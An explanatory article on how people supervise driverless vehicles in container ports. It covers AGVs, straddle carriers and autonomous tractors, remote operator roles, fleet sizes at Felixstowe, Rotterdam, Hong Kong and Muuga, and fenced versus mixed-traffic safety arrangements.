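# Human supervision of driverless vehicles in container ports

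## Container terminals and their driverless vehicles

A container terminal is the part of a port where containers, the standard steel boxes of sea freight, pass between ships, trains and road trucks. Vehicles carry them between the quay, storage yard, rail tracks and gate, which the industry calls horizontal transport. At most terminals people still drive those vehicles. Since 1993 a small but growing number of terminals have automated some or all of the driving, while people supervise from a cab, the yard or a control room. What a supervisor can usefully do depends on how the vehicle navigates, what it can detect and who else uses the same lanes.

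### From ship to gate

When a ship berths, the terminal operating system, the software that decides which container moves where and when, has already reserved a place in the yard for each import container. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes this software as a platform that communicates with all the equipment in a terminal, tracks containers through sensors and cameras, and directs their movements. Planners use the software to prepare the unloading sequence, and control-room staff step in when events on the quay depart from the plan.

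A ship-to-shore crane lifts the container off the ship. Its operator usually sits in a cabin on the crane, but APM Terminals Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam opened in 2015 with the first remotely controlled quay cranes, according to Schuler (2015). At ECT, the Rotterdam company that built the first automated terminal, a crane team had three members, compared with eight at a conventional terminal. The three rotated between the crane, the radio operator's post on the ship and the control room.

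The terminal operating system then assigns the container a vehicle. In older terminals, this order often has to pass through middleware, software that translates between the terminal operating system and the control systems of machines from different makers. Port Technology (2026), introducing an article by Marco Fehmer of the firm DSP, adds that integrating these systems also requires governance, since several teams have to coordinate their decisions.

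Ports differ in how they transfer containers between vehicles and yard cranes. Forkliftaction's *APM selects machines for new terminal* describes a driverless carrier at Maasvlakte II that takes up to two containers from the quay at 22 km/h and lifts them onto a storage rack. An automated yard crane on rails later collects each container and puts it in the stack, on a road truck or on its way to the rail terminal. Because of the rack, neither machine has to wait for the other. At Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, the newer yard cranes can run fully automatically, but *Port of Felixstowe Bolsters Operations with Arrival of New AeRTG Cranes*, from the local port health authority (SCPHA), reports that an operator in a remote-control suite performs the lift to or from the vehicle.

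When a haulier's truck comes for the container, cameras at the gate read the numbers on the truck and the container, and radio tags identify the truck. Clerks used to do this by hand. GAO found that all ten of the largest US container ports had such a gate at one or more terminals by June 2023. The haulier's truck has a human driver, who at some terminals shares lanes with the driverless vehicles.

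### Three types of vehicle

The oldest type is the automated guided vehicle, or AGV, a flat carrier that follows programmed routes. According to Hutchison Ports, the group that owns ECT and Felixstowe, an AGV tracks transponders under the terminal surface and uses lasers for safety. A transponder is a small radio tag that gives the vehicle its exact position when the vehicle's antenna passes over it. The lasers detect obstacles in the path. AGVs work on dedicated routes in an area closed to vehicles with drivers. An ordinary AGV cannot pick up a container, so it has to wait for a crane. The rack system at Maasvlakte II is designed to remove that wait.

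An automated straddle carrier stands on tall legs over a container, picks it up, carries it and can stack it, so a quay crane can put the container on the ground and return to the ship. Positioning methods vary. The first fleet, at Patrick Terminals in Brisbane, combined satellite positioning with radar. According to GAO, these machines use sensors, cameras and software. Its definition covers both carriers that run without human intervention and carriers that a worker controls remotely. Ports of Auckland chose automated straddle carriers for its automation programme.

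The third type, the autonomous terminal tractor, is the most like a self-driving lorry, and some models have no cab. It navigates largely by lidar, which measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something about 30 metres away. Many thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. The newer Felixstowe tractors carry 128-line lidar, which scans at 128 vertical angles. More lines leave smaller gaps between beams, so several of them are more likely to hit a low or narrow object.

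The tractor compares what it senses with a stored map. ABI Research's *The First Driverless Addition to Felixstowe's Operations* notes that the fleet management system at Felixstowe holds a digital map of the port, and that 360-degree cameras supplement the lidar. Freight Online's *Driverless vehicles deployed at the Port of Felixstowe* gives a positioning accuracy of 2 centimetres and a steering accuracy of half a degree for the first vehicles there. Satellite positioning can help, but a tractor can manage without it. The Shanghai manufacturer Westwell (2026) reports that in March 2026 its fleet of 12 tractors and six flat carriers at a terminal in Abu Dhabi worked normally with no satellite signal, using lidar, odometry (distance measured from the turning of the wheels) and inertial sensors, which register acceleration and rotation.

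An AGV uses transponders to fix its position and lasers to detect obstacles, so a fault in one system leaves the other intact. A tractor uses lidar for both, so dirt or heavy rain on a sensor may degrade both functions at once unless the cameras and inertial sensors compensate. Hutchison Ports says its tractors are safer and more efficient than trucks with human drivers, but gives no figures.

All three types take their transport orders from the terminal operating system, usually through a fleet management system that handles routes and right of way. The AGV then follows its programmed route, while the tractor has more freedom to steer around obstacles. At Felixstowe, the routing instructions travel over a private 5G network, a mobile network that serves only the port. Computer Weekly's *Hutchison Ports completes private 5G network at UK hub* reports that the port's previous 4G system reliably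 sent work instructions to tablets in drivers' cabs, but was replaced because a driverless fleet needs a continuous connection, very short delays when a person intervenes remotely, and capacity for several live video feeds when an operator needs a closer look. The new network has two cores and overlapping radio coverage, so it keeps working when a tower fails. Remote supervisors, who monitor vehicles from elsewhere and can stop or restart them, see the vehicles only through this network.

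No vehicle can drive itself everywhere. Each has an operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and traffic in which it is approved to drive itself. Builders largely fix an AGV's domain when they lay the transponders and put up the fence. A tractor's domain can grow route by route. The first two driverless tractors at Felixstowe, which the port announced in December 2022, initially ran on a single route between the Trinity container terminal and the northern rail terminal.

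### From Rotterdam in 1993 to mixed traffic

Queen Beatrix opened the world's first automated terminal, ECT's Delta/Sea-Land Terminal in Rotterdam, on 25 June 1993. According to ECT's own history, the company started to explore automation in 1983 in response to uneven workloads, rising wages and growing volumes. Its American customer Sea-Land signed a contract for an automated terminal in April 1988, and tests began that summer. Forkliftaction's *ECT orders 42 Li-ion AGVs for Rotterdam* incorrectly gives 1983 as the opening year, probably because ECT started to explore automation then.

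AGVs for containers did not exist when ECT signed. In an interview with ECT, two of the project's leaders recall seeing a similar vehicle drive around a hall at a Mercedes factory, but it could never have carried 30 or 40 tonnes outdoors in salt air. Only the German company Gottwald would build one for a fixed price, and ECT rejected the first vehicle because it positioned itself too imprecisely. Gulls pecked the transponders out of the quay until the engineers fitted smaller ones and covered them with paste. Gulls also stopped the vehicles, which misidentified passing birds as people, so the engineers delayed the stop signal by a few milliseconds. Designers of every later system have also had to balance the risk of unnecessary stops against the risk of stopping too late.

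Automation spread slowly. Automated cargo-handling equipment reached the Port of Los Angeles only in 2014, according to the UCLA Labor Center (2023), and by 2023 three of the 12 terminals in the Los Angeles and Long Beach complex had some degree of automation. Maasvlakte II opened in 2015 with 62 battery-powered automated guided vehicles (AGVs).

The larger change in method came when driverless vehicles left the fenced area and began to share lanes with vehicles driven by people, an arrangement called mixed traffic. Hutchison Ports and Westwell became partners in October 2019, and their cabless tractors served a barge and then a small feeder ship at Terminal D in Thailand in the autumn of 2020. In January 2021 the tractors served a large ocean-going ship alongside trucks with drivers. Hutchison Ports counts this as the first "true" mixed traffic with such vehicles at any port. Mixed traffic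 has since become the usual plan for driverless tractors.

### Fleets in late 2026

Announcements of driverless fleets tend not to distinguish between vehicles on order, vehicles on site and vehicles in operation. The table gives each number separately for the main European sites and Hong Kong, with the date of the latest report.

| Site and type | Ordered | Delivered | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
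| Felixstowe, tractors | 100 (July 2026) | at least 36 (November 2025) | 34 (November 2025) |
| Maasvlakte II, AGVs | up to 71 beyond the original 62 | total not stated | 62 (at opening, 2015) |
| Maasvlakte II, tractors | 30 | 10 (April 2026) | 5 past site tests (November 2025) |
| Hong Kong, tractors | not stated | 6 | 6 (April 2026) |
| Teesport, tractors | number not stated | none reported | none reported |

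Reported fleet sizes can confuse vehicles ordered with vehicles in operation, as at Felixstowe. The port and Westwell announced an agreement for 100 tractors in 2023, according to Trans.info's *Felixstowe to expand autonomous truck fleet to 100 units*, and the later orders are part of that total. The first 34 began work at Trinity Terminal in early 2025. Multimodal's *Port of Felixstowe receives second Autonomous Truck order* (2025) reports that the port received the first two tractors from a second batch of 34 on 20 November that year. Port Strategy's *Felixstowe scales autonomous truck fleet* (2026) reported the third order on 6 July 2026. In the announcement, which Port Technology's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100 units* carried, Westwell's chairman spoke of 100 tractors "in operation". The port had only just ordered the last of them, so 100 is the size of the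 planned fleet.

The same mistake occurs with the tractors at Maasvlakte II. El Estrecho Digital's *APM Terminals Maasvlakte II incorporates five new electric autonomous tractors* (2026) puts the "operational fleet" at ten, but also reports that the newest five had passed only their factory tests and would start site tests in the following months. The first five had finished site tests by November 2025. The operator expects to have the full fleet of 30 in early 2027, when the tractors will carry containers between the yard cranes and the rail terminal in mixed traffic. The AGVs remain on the quay side of the yard, where APM Terminals is expanding the control system to manage more than 140 of them. Their manufacturer, Konecranes, handed over its 1,000th AGV there on 8 September 2026, but APM Terminals' announcement (2026) does not give the number in service.

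Hong Kong's six tractors have no cab and started regular work in 2026 after trials that began in mid-2023. They work at Terminal 4, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *HPH Trust Unveils Hong Kong's First Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026). The Standard quotes the operator as saying that about 90% of trucks still have drivers. If the six tractors are the other 10%, that figure covers only about 60 trucks, presumably those at the berths where the tractors work and not the operator's whole fleet.

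Teesport, in north-east England, is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, PD Teesport invited bids for driverless vehicles in an existing terminal (*Autonomous Horizontal Transport In Teesport Container Terminal 2*, 2025). The resulting contract with Westwell was worth £3.81 million, according to Cracknell's *UK ports must move beyond automation trials to seize a global opportunity* (2026).

China had 60 automated terminals in operation as of 2025, 30 of which handle containers, Li Xinghu, a vice minister of transport, said in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China home to eight of world's top 10 ports by cargo throughput* (2026). In January 2024, the ministry's count was 18 container terminals, according to CGTN's *China leads world's automated container terminals amid smart technology boom* (2024). These counts don't show how many driverless vehicles each terminal runs, and an automated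 terminal may have automated only its yard cranes. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, found in 2021 that most of the world's 53 automated terminals had automated the yard and only a few had automated the route from quay to yard, according to Freight News. The 53 terminals together held about 4% of the world's container capacity.

Chinese sources report large gains at individual ports. Xiamen's terminal developed driverless trucks with China Mobile and Dongfeng Motor (China Daily, 2026). The Fujian Provincial Government (2026) reports 70% fewer frontline staff and 20% higher efficiency there, but it attributes both to the unmanned yard as a whole, so the vehicles' contribution is unknown. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) credits Qingdao's automated terminal with 60.6 containers per crane per hour in December 2024, against 25 to 28 at traditional docks, but this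 compares a record with a normal rate.

### Why operators automate, and why in steps

*Container Terminal Automation*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, summarises research by Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis on why managers automated their terminals. Safety was the main reason, followed by lower handling cost per container, steadier performance and control of labour costs. The safety gains have matched expectations most closely. Savings in handling cost and the reduction in variability were smaller than expected, while labour savings slightly exceeded the forecast. Some caution is warranted because these findings are based on the judgement of managers who had already committed their companies to automation.

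Outside assessments are less favourable. Port officials and operators told GAO that automation can protect workers by separating them from machines, but some also said that automated equipment moves containers more slowly. GAO looked for published studies of the effects and found too few to support broad conclusions. The International Transport Forum judged that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size matter more to its performance than its level of automation. One of GAO's interviewees thought a terminal needs to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million twenty-foot containers a year to earn back the investment, and most US ports handle fewer.

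A new terminal can be automated from the day it opens, as Maasvlakte II was, because its builders can lay out pavement, fences and cranes around the machines. Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis observe that existing terminals automate selected parts because a complete conversion could badly disrupt operations. According to GAO, they usually start with gates, which need little new infrastructure, then automate cranes and other handling equipment, and finally add advanced planning software. Patrick Terminals in Sydney is an exception. It tested its straddle carriers on an adjacent site, then closed the terminal for three days to switch over.

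British ports have particular reason to automate slowly. Cracknell is programme director at Zenzic, a government-backed body for self-driving transport, which commissioned the engineering firm WSP to study port automation. WSP found that more than 95% of the country's ports are brownfield sites, with old infrastructure and little room to build. It expects them to add driverless vehicles gradually among conventional ones. The other obstacles Cracknell lists are gaps in connectivity and cybersecurity, high initial costs with an uncertain return, workers' concerns about their jobs, and separate rules for land, water and public roads that leave liability unclear.

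Tractors suit this gradual approach better than AGVs do. A port can buy them in batches, run them on its existing roads, and postpone the next batch if the last one performs poorly. Woolcock (2026), in *Electrification & Automation*, describes the automation of electric terminal tractors as still at an early stage but advancing rapidly. The drawback is that the driverless vehicles have to work among people for years, and perhaps permanently.

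## The people who supervise a driverless vehicle

A truck driver in a container terminal steers, looks out for people on foot, finds a way round obstacles and reports a flat tyre. When the vehicle drives itself, people still have to do parts of that job, and terminals divide the work between the cab, the yard and a control room. It is more useful to distinguish these people by what they see, which commands they have and how soon they must use them than by their job titles. In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) found a wide variety of terms for similar work, such as "mobility manager" at Nissan and "fleet response specialist" at Waymo.

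### Six roles

A safety driver sits in the cab with a steering wheel and brakes, sees the road directly and takes over as soon as the vehicle makes a mistake. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, recorded what safety drivers did at two sites, then worked out which tasks could move to a control room. Some could not, such as confirming that a junction or crossing is clear, which a vehicle with an empty cab has to do itself.

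A yard attendant works on the ground near the vehicles. Wolf and colleagues describe this person as a field operator who, before the shift, unplugs the vehicle from its charger, checks that it is roadworthy and switches on its sensors. If remote help later fails, the field operator drives the vehicle manually or removes it. The attendant sees obstacles in person rather than on a screen, and can sometimes stop a vehicle directly. Hong Kong's driverless trucks have emergency stop rods and LED displays for communicating with staff, according to The Standard. A tractor without a cab has no steering wheel, so if it breaks down it may have to be driven remotely or towed.

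A remote supervisor watches several vehicles from a control room, usually on a map with status messages and alarms, and can stop a vehicle or release it to continue. A dispatcher decides which vehicle goes where, sends vehicles to charge and reroutes them around delays. Wolf and colleagues combine both jobs in a "fleet manager", who does not steer and makes no safety-critical decisions. The jobs are easier to separate in a container terminal, because the terminal operating system already assigns the containers and a dispatcher only has to step in when the plan fails.

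Remote assistants and remote drivers both deal with one vehicle at a time, but only remote drivers do any of the driving. Bogdoll and colleagues take their definitions of the two roles from SAE International, the engineering body that defined the standard levels of driving automation. In remote assistance, a person at a distance provides information when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle continues to steer, brake and watch for obstacles, so the assistant does not have to respond in real time. In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle performs some or all of those tasks in real time.

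A vehicle can therefore change category during a single trip. With a remote assistant, it stays at Level 4, which means it drives itself within its operating domain and can reach a safe stop without help. When a remote driver takes over, the vehicle drops to Level 1 or 2, the levels of driver-support systems in ordinary cars.

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes three methods of remote driving. In direct control, the person uses a steering wheel and pedals, and the vehicle carries out the commands unchanged. In shared control, the vehicle can override a command that would cause a collision. In trajectory guidance, the person specifies a path and a speed, which the vehicle follows exactly.

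A remote assistant works with a mouse and keyboard instead. The assistant can click a series of points on a map or camera image, choose one of several paths the vehicle calculated, or mark an area as free space or an obstacle. These methods are less work for the person and less affected by a slow network, but they need more of the vehicle's software to be working. If a tractor can no longer recognise objects, for example, choosing from its calculated paths won't help, and someone has to drive it.

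### What happens if nobody acts

The roles differ most in what follows when the person does nothing.

| Role | Time to act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | At once | The vehicle may continue into the hazard |
| Yard attendant | At once to stop a vehicle, no fixed limit to recover one | A moving vehicle relies on its own sensors, and a broken-down one blocks the lane |
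| Remote supervisor | Depends on which faults the vehicle detects itself | Healthy vehicles keep working, but so does one with an undetected fault |
| Remote assistant | No real-time limit | The vehicle stays where it stopped |
| Remote driver | Continuously | Depends on the design |
| Dispatcher | Set by the work plan | Containers arrive late |

In remote driving, much depends on whether the system stops the vehicle when no new commands arrive. Majstorović and colleagues describe a system in which the operator sends the path in segments of several metres, and the vehicle stops at the end of a segment if it has not received another. Another system turns every movement of the wheel and pedals into a path that ends in a standstill. Plain direct control has no such stop built in, so it needs a separate safeguard for an inattentive operator or a lost connection.

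The phrase "human in the loop" covers all these people without distinguishing between them. Fernride, a Munich company that automates terminal tractors, has used it in more than one sense. *Automating Horizontal Transport*, a 2024 presentation by Fernride and a customer (Szelei and Uibokant), credits a "human-in-the-loop" with keeping the system available nearly 100% of the time. *Human-Assisted Autonomy*, a Port Technology article by two Fernride managers, adds that human support builds "an additional safety net" around the automation.

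A supplier that offers a human in the loop should be able to say whether that person restarts stopped tractors or watches for pedestrians that the sensors miss. Restarting a tractor makes it more productive, and a slow response only delays work. But a person who has to notice pedestrians is part of the safety system, and someone may die if they respond too slowly.

### A blocked lane, from detection to restart

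Port Technology's examples of a blocked path include a fallen container and a misplaced twist lock, the steel fitting that fastens containers together at their corners. A diagram by Wolf and colleagues shows the stages of an event such as a twist lock lying in a driverless tractor's lane. They based the diagram on published research and discussions with experts but have not yet tested it in real operation.

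The vehicle detects obstacles without human help. On Fernride's tractors, the hazard zone monitor reduces speed when it detects an object in front, according to Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025). If the tractor cannot calculate a valid path, it stops in the lane as its minimal risk condition. If its sensors miss an object such as a twist lock, the tractor does not respond to it, and the remote staff have no reason to look.

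The stopped tractor automatically sends a request to a remote operator, Wolf and colleagues' term for a person who can act as either assistant or driver. A fleet manager who notices a vehicle behaving oddly can also ask an operator to check it, even if the vehicle has reported nothing. When several vehicles need help at once, the fleet manager decides which gets help first.

To diagnose the problem, the operator connects to the tractor and studies its video, its data and a map. The operator has to determine whether the object is real, whether the tractor has a fault and whether anyone is nearby. A wet patch or a shadow can look much like a small piece of steel on camera.

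The right command depends on what is in the lane. If the object has gone, the operator only has to let the tractor continue. If it is a fallen container, the operator might choose a path around it. That path may cross a solid line and briefly take the tractor outside its operating domain, in which case the operator has to keep watching. If it is a twist lock, a yard attendant can pick it up once the lane is safe to enter.

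If the operator decides that the sensors were wrong, they can mark the area as free space. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that, under SAE's definition, a remote assistant cannot supply this kind of information, because recognising objects is part of driving. The operator has no deadline and so has time to think, but if they mistake a real object for a false detection, they may send the tractor straight into it unless an independent protective stop intervenes.

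To restart the tractor, the operator authorises it to leave its minimal risk condition, watches it pass the obstruction and then disconnects. If the network is too poor or the tractor has a defect, the tractor stays where it is. The operator then switches off the automated driving, and a field operator goes out to the tractor.

### Regaining awareness of the scene

A driver in the cab has been watching the lane before an obstacle appears, but a remote operator who connects after the vehicle has stopped has to work out from scratch what is around it, what it was doing and what is likely to happen next. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for this understanding.

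Dix and colleagues argued in 2021 that one person cannot support a vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because building situation awareness takes too much mental effort. Wolf and colleagues separate the roles of fleet manager and remote operator for this reason. A fleet manager could also send a stop command, since that takes little time, but they are unsure whether someone watching the whole fleet would be aware enough of one vehicle to do so. They accept that one person might do both jobs in a small fleet, but nobody watches the other vehicles while that person is helping one.

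Better displays can solve part of the problem. Majstorović and colleagues consider reduced situation awareness a critical challenge of direct control, because the operator sees only a visual display of sensor data. Researchers have tried adaptable interfaces, head-mounted displays, and screens that compensate for transmission delay by showing the predicted positions of the vehicle and nearby traffic.

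HHLA, a Hamburg port company that has invested in Fernride, gave a more favorable account in 2023. *The road from teleoperation to full automation* reports that Fernride's remote drivers said they had a better overview than in a truck. Both accounts may be right, since cameras can cover a cab's blind spots but a remote driver loses the feel of the vehicle and some sense of depth. HHLA gave no measurements, and the drivers were describing their employer's product.

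The timing of a vehicle's call to an operator may matter as much as the operator's screen. In Wolf and colleagues' design, a vehicle can call an operator to monitor it when a situation is complex or uncertain, before the vehicle has to stop. The operator then sees the problem develop, but also gets more calls, some of them unnecessary. How quickly an operator must respond is still an open question that Wolf and colleagues leave to practical tests.

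Training probably helps too. A conference summary in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2025* reports a strong link between remote drivers' experience and both their efficiency and their safety. The finding comes from a service that has run for two years on public streets with nobody in the driver's seat. Its remote drivers get constant practice, while a port supervisor who takes over driving a few times per shift gets much less, and will get even less as the automation improves.

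### Fernride's tractors at Muuga

The most detailed public account of moving supervision from the cab to a control room comes from the port of Muuga, near the Estonian capital Tallinn. HHLA's subsidiary there, HHLA TK Estonia, began a joint project with Fernride in January 2023, starting with remote driving. According to PortNews' *HHLA TK Estonia and FERNRIDE strengthen collaboration* (2023), the partners started to add autonomous driving only after a remotely driven tractor had carried its first containers between quay and yard, and they aimed for at least 80 to 90% autonomy.

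The control station described in HHLA's 2023 article had a steering wheel, pedals and a six-segment screen that showed a panoramic view of the terminal. The terminal was just outside the window, but blinds covered the glass to keep reflections off the screen. The tractors were to drive the easy routes themselves, and the remote driver was to take over for difficult manoeuvres, such as those on ramps. HHLA also says a person could help in heavy snow and fog, though these conditions affect the remote driver's cameras as well.

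Fernride's *Automating Horizontal Transport* (2024) reports that the tractors worked in an unfenced area alongside people on foot, conventional trucks and handling equipment. Szelei and Uibokant add that the connection used the public mobile network, unlike the private network at Felixstowe. Fernride's chief executive, Hendrik Kramer, has said that European rules require a permit for an empty cab, so someone had to stay on board during these years. A remotely controlled tractor could therefore occupy two people, one in the cab and one at the screen.

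In November 2024, Fernride's safety concept passed an evaluation by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which Fernride (2024) called the first stage towards certification. On 10 July 2025, HHLA (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had certified the concept and system design, the Estonian Transport Administration had given its approval, and the transition to driverless operation had begun. The terminal then had three tractors. Kramer told Tech.eu that Fernride had listed 5,000 potential risks and planned measures against them, including ten safety functions in the system.

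The sources differ on how far the transition had gone. FreightWaves' *Fernride launches first driverless terminal tractor operations in Europe* describes paid work with nobody in the cab. TÜV SÜD was more cautious in its own announcement. It called its assessment an intermediate step towards CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, and wrote that the first driverless test runs were still in preparation. The approval was therefore in place by 10 July 2025, but there is no firm date for the start of routine driverless work.

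One person was to supervise all three tractors once the cabs were empty. Fernride advertised one person for every four tractors and planned to give each person more. Kramer calls these people "driver managers". They can send a tractor a simple command or take full control of it, for example when a bird blocks the way. While they steer one tractor, they cannot properly watch the others, so those have to be safe without them.

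Fernride planned for truck drivers to become remote operators and for the terminal's own staff to run the system. It is less clear who ran it in 2025. Kramer told Tech.eu that the customer's team operates the system, but he told FreightWaves that Fernride employees were handling the vehicles. He also told FreightWaves that Fernride would train customers' operators and service teams in 2026, then leave the sites and provide support through a hotline. The FreightWaves account is more specific and probably closer to the truth.

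Such a transfer also moves responsibility. *Status of CAT in public and private areas* (Muthakana, Westerink-Duijzer and van Stekelenburg, 2026), a Dutch review of automated yards, found that site owners, technology providers and regulators share responsibility for monitoring, safety oversight and training, often without a clear governance structure. Fernride updates its software continuously over the network, so a terminal's supervisors would have to learn of every change in how the tractors behave from a supplier that no longer has anyone on site.

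Fernride's priorities have since shifted towards defence. In September 2025 it raised €18 million to develop military uses, and on 17 December the German drone maker Quantum Systems bought the company, according to Sraders (2025) in *Quantum Systems buys autonomous trucking startup Fernride following pivot to defence*. Quantum's co-chief executive promised to continue port operations. In the press release, published in Soldier Systems' *Quantum Systems Acquires FERNRIDE* (2025), Kramer prioritised defence and said the experience would return to civilian logistics "in the future".

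HHLA is still investing in Muuga. World Port Development reports that the company has ordered two battery-powered yard cranes for delivery in late 2026. Fernride's undated product page, *Automated Horizontal Transport in Container Terminals*, presents the terminal as its reference site but describes it as still working towards fully autonomous transport and gives no fleet size. There seems to be no public confirmation that HHLA's staff took over supervision in 2026, or that the fleet grew beyond three tractors.

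### Driverless vehicles at airports

Like container ports, airports run heavy vehicles on fixed routes in restricted areas. Japan Airlines has introduced a driverless cargo tractor at Fukuoka, after doing the same at Haneda and Narita. It can tow up to 14 tonnes and travels a 1.7-kilometre route between the domestic cargo terminal and an equipment area, according to the trade publication AviationPros. The report gives no details of who monitors the tractor, so it is unclear from the report how much labour the airline has saved.

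At Tallinn Airport, the Estonian company Auve Tech runs eight-seat shuttles that carry maintenance staff and tools between hangars. It received permission in August 2026 to remove the operators on board, and demonstrated the service on 7 October. AviationPros reports that each shuttle still has its own remote supervisor, so for now the job has moved to a control room but has not been eliminated. Auve Tech is developing a system that would let one person supervise several shuttles.

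Auve Tech reports an average autonomy rate of 99.9% over about 1,000 kilometres a week. If the rate refers to distance, people drive the shuttles for only about one kilometre a week, yet every shuttle has a full-time observer. At Muuga, one person was to supervise three tractors in busier traffic. The shuttles may have more supervision because they carry passengers, whom a sudden stop could injure, or because the permission is only a few months old. The autonomy rate alone does not determine how many supervisors a fleet needs, because it measures only how often people take over. A supervisor who has to catch a rare dangerous error must keep watching even when there is nothing to do.

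## Fenced zones and mixed traffic

A supervisor has much less to watch for when nobody can walk or drive into a vehicle's path. Terminals can keep people away from driverless vehicles with a barrier, with a software boundary, or by having them use the same ground at different times. They can also let everyone share the lanes. Each arrangement depends on an assumption about where people are, and people can get hurt when that assumption is wrong.

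### What each arrangement assumes

Physical separation means a fence, wall or other barrier, with a gate for people who have work to do inside. It is assumed that no one is in the zone unless they have been let in. The barrier does not protect a technician who is already inside from the vehicles.

A geofence is a boundary that exists only in software. The vehicle compares its position with the boundary and does not cross it, or the control system does not plan routes across it. Ports of Auckland, for example, used a geofence with its automated straddle carriers. A geofence restricts only vehicles, and a person can walk across it without noticing. It works if people stay on their side, if staff drew the boundary in the right place and if every vehicle's position is tracked correctly.

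With separation in time, people and vehicles take turns on the same ground. In *Safety in docks* (2014), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, accepts this for vehicle ramps onto ships. A port should either build a protected walkway on the ramp or make sure that pedestrians and vehicles never use it at the same time. The danger comes when vehicles restart, because someone must be sure that everyone has left.

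In mixed traffic, people may be anywhere in the shared lanes, so a driverless vehicle has to detect them and brake, and they have to follow rules for behaving near it. People on foot are far more vulnerable than drivers, who have a cab around them. A port can keep pedestrians out of the lanes and still let driverless and human-driven vehicles share them.

HSE advises ports to separate pedestrians from vehicles wherever they share a workspace, either by excluding pedestrians or by giving them their own routes. Anyone who has to enter a high-risk area may need further protection, such as a safe system of work. HSENI, Northern Ireland's regulator, gives similar advice in *Traffic movements in ports and docks* (2019) and adds that port layouts can change regularly. A geofence is easier to move than a physical fence, but staff then have to learn the new boundary.

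### How to enter ECT's AGV area

ECT's rules show how much work it takes to keep people safe in a closed zone. Hutchison Ports ECT Rotterdam's *Veiligheidshandboek*, a safety handbook from April 2019, covers employees and outside workers at the company's Delta and Euromax terminals. At Delta, the AGV area runs from beneath the quay cranes to the points where automatic stacking cranes take over the containers. The handbook's general rules, combined with its instructions for working on a stationary crane from a raised platform, give this sequence:

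1. ECT decides who may go in. Trained staff in ten job groups may enter without an escort, among them mechanics, refrigeration technicians and the forklift drivers who move bins of twist locks. Everyone else needs an escort.
2. For maintenance or project work, the team obtains a work permit, which sets out the precautions. The permit issuer also contacts the control room.
3. Control-room staff create a secured area in the software, which blocks AGVs from entering it.
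4. The workers report to the planning and control employee responsible for the area before they go in. They must be able to reach this person at all times.
5. An ECT vehicle escorts the platform to the crane. Every vehicle with a driver in the AGV area has to show a flashing light.
6. Once the platform is in position, the crew puts a chassis carrying two 20-foot containers on each side of it, at right angles to the quay.

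The software block comes first because the crew would otherwise drive in among moving AGVs. The containers protect against a mistake in the block, such as a zone drawn around the wrong crane. An AGV that entered by mistake would probably hit a loaded chassis before it reached the platform.

At Euromax, nobody may enter the AGV area without the planning and control employee's permission. Outside workers need an escort in the area, unless they belong to a contractor's crew that the terminal has trained for it. Staff go in as little as possible. When a machine stops, the control room first tries to reset or restart it remotely.

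Under these rules, the planning and control employee in the control room protects people mainly by knowing who is inside and keeping vehicles away from them, rather than by watching video. The handbook does not describe an interlock, a device that would stop the AGVs when someone opens a gate. Access therefore seems to depend on people reporting in, although ECT also has more detailed internal procedures. Anyone who sees dangerous work also has the right and the duty to stop it.

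### Shared lanes at Felixstowe and Hong Kong

Felixstowe belongs to the same group as ECT but takes the opposite approach. According to the port's *Haulier Information*, a set of answers for visiting truck drivers, its driverless tractors have no separate work area and run alongside conventional trucks on the quayside and across the lanes of the yard cranes.

Hauliers drive near the driverless tractors without asking a control room for permission, but they must follow a few rules. All traffic gives way to the tractors at junctions and at the ends of container rows. Drivers may never overtake a tractor, whose top speed of 20 mph is also the port's speed limit. They may pull into a row ahead of a tractor if they keep 8 metres away. The port describes this distance as one truck and trailer length, but a full-size articulated lorry is about twice as long. At 20 mph, a tractor covers 8 metres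 in roughly 0.9 seconds, so a driver who misjudges the gap leaves the tractor little time to respond.

The port introduced the arrangement in steps. WorldCargo News (2024) reports that the first of four quayside phases began on 22 April 2024, with the tractors on set routes. Employees and visitors, including hauliers, received training beforehand. Each tractor has an LED panel that shows other drivers where it is about to turn.

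Hong Kong's driverless trucks also run among conventional vehicles, and The Standard reports that the driverless trucks match the conventional ones in speed and load. The operator plans to raise the driverless share at three more terminals, depending on performance, but has set no target. Neither The Standard nor Maritime Logistics Professional reports any right-of-way rules there, so it is unclear whether other drivers have to give way to the driverless trucks, as they do at Felixstowe.

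A supervisor at ECT can assume that a lane is empty unless someone has reported in. At Felixstowe or in Hong Kong, a supervisor has to assume that someone may be there and cannot watch every lane at once, so most of the protection has to come from the vehicle's sensors and brakes and from other people obeying the rules.

### People who have to cross the line

Few terminals are purely fenced or purely mixed, because some jobs bring people close to the vehicles whatever the layout.

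Container lashers fasten and release the rods and twist locks that hold containers in place on a ship. They do part of this work on the quay, under or near the crane, where the vehicle also waits for its container. A fence there would block the vehicle. At Laem Chabang, the Thai port where Hutchison Ports first used these tractors, workers now handle twist locks in a secure place behind the crane, so nobody has to stand directly beneath it, according to WorldCargo News. Lashing is dangerous for other reasons too. The *2025 PMA Annual Report*, from the Pacific Maritime Association, the employers' body for US West Coast ports, lists an injury rate of 6.15 for lashers, compared with 2.51 for longshore workers as a whole.

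At some terminals, people routinely work in the "unmanned" area. Hutchison Ports ECT Rotterdam lets refrigeration technicians, who check and repair the cooling units of containers in the yard, into the AGV area without an escort. During a fault, they and the terminal's mechanics may also work in a stack while its automatic cranes are running, provided this creates no risk. For any other job, ECT takes the stack and its crane out of service. At Euromax, technicians walk between their platforms through open-ended containers that serve as protected corridors inside the fenced area.

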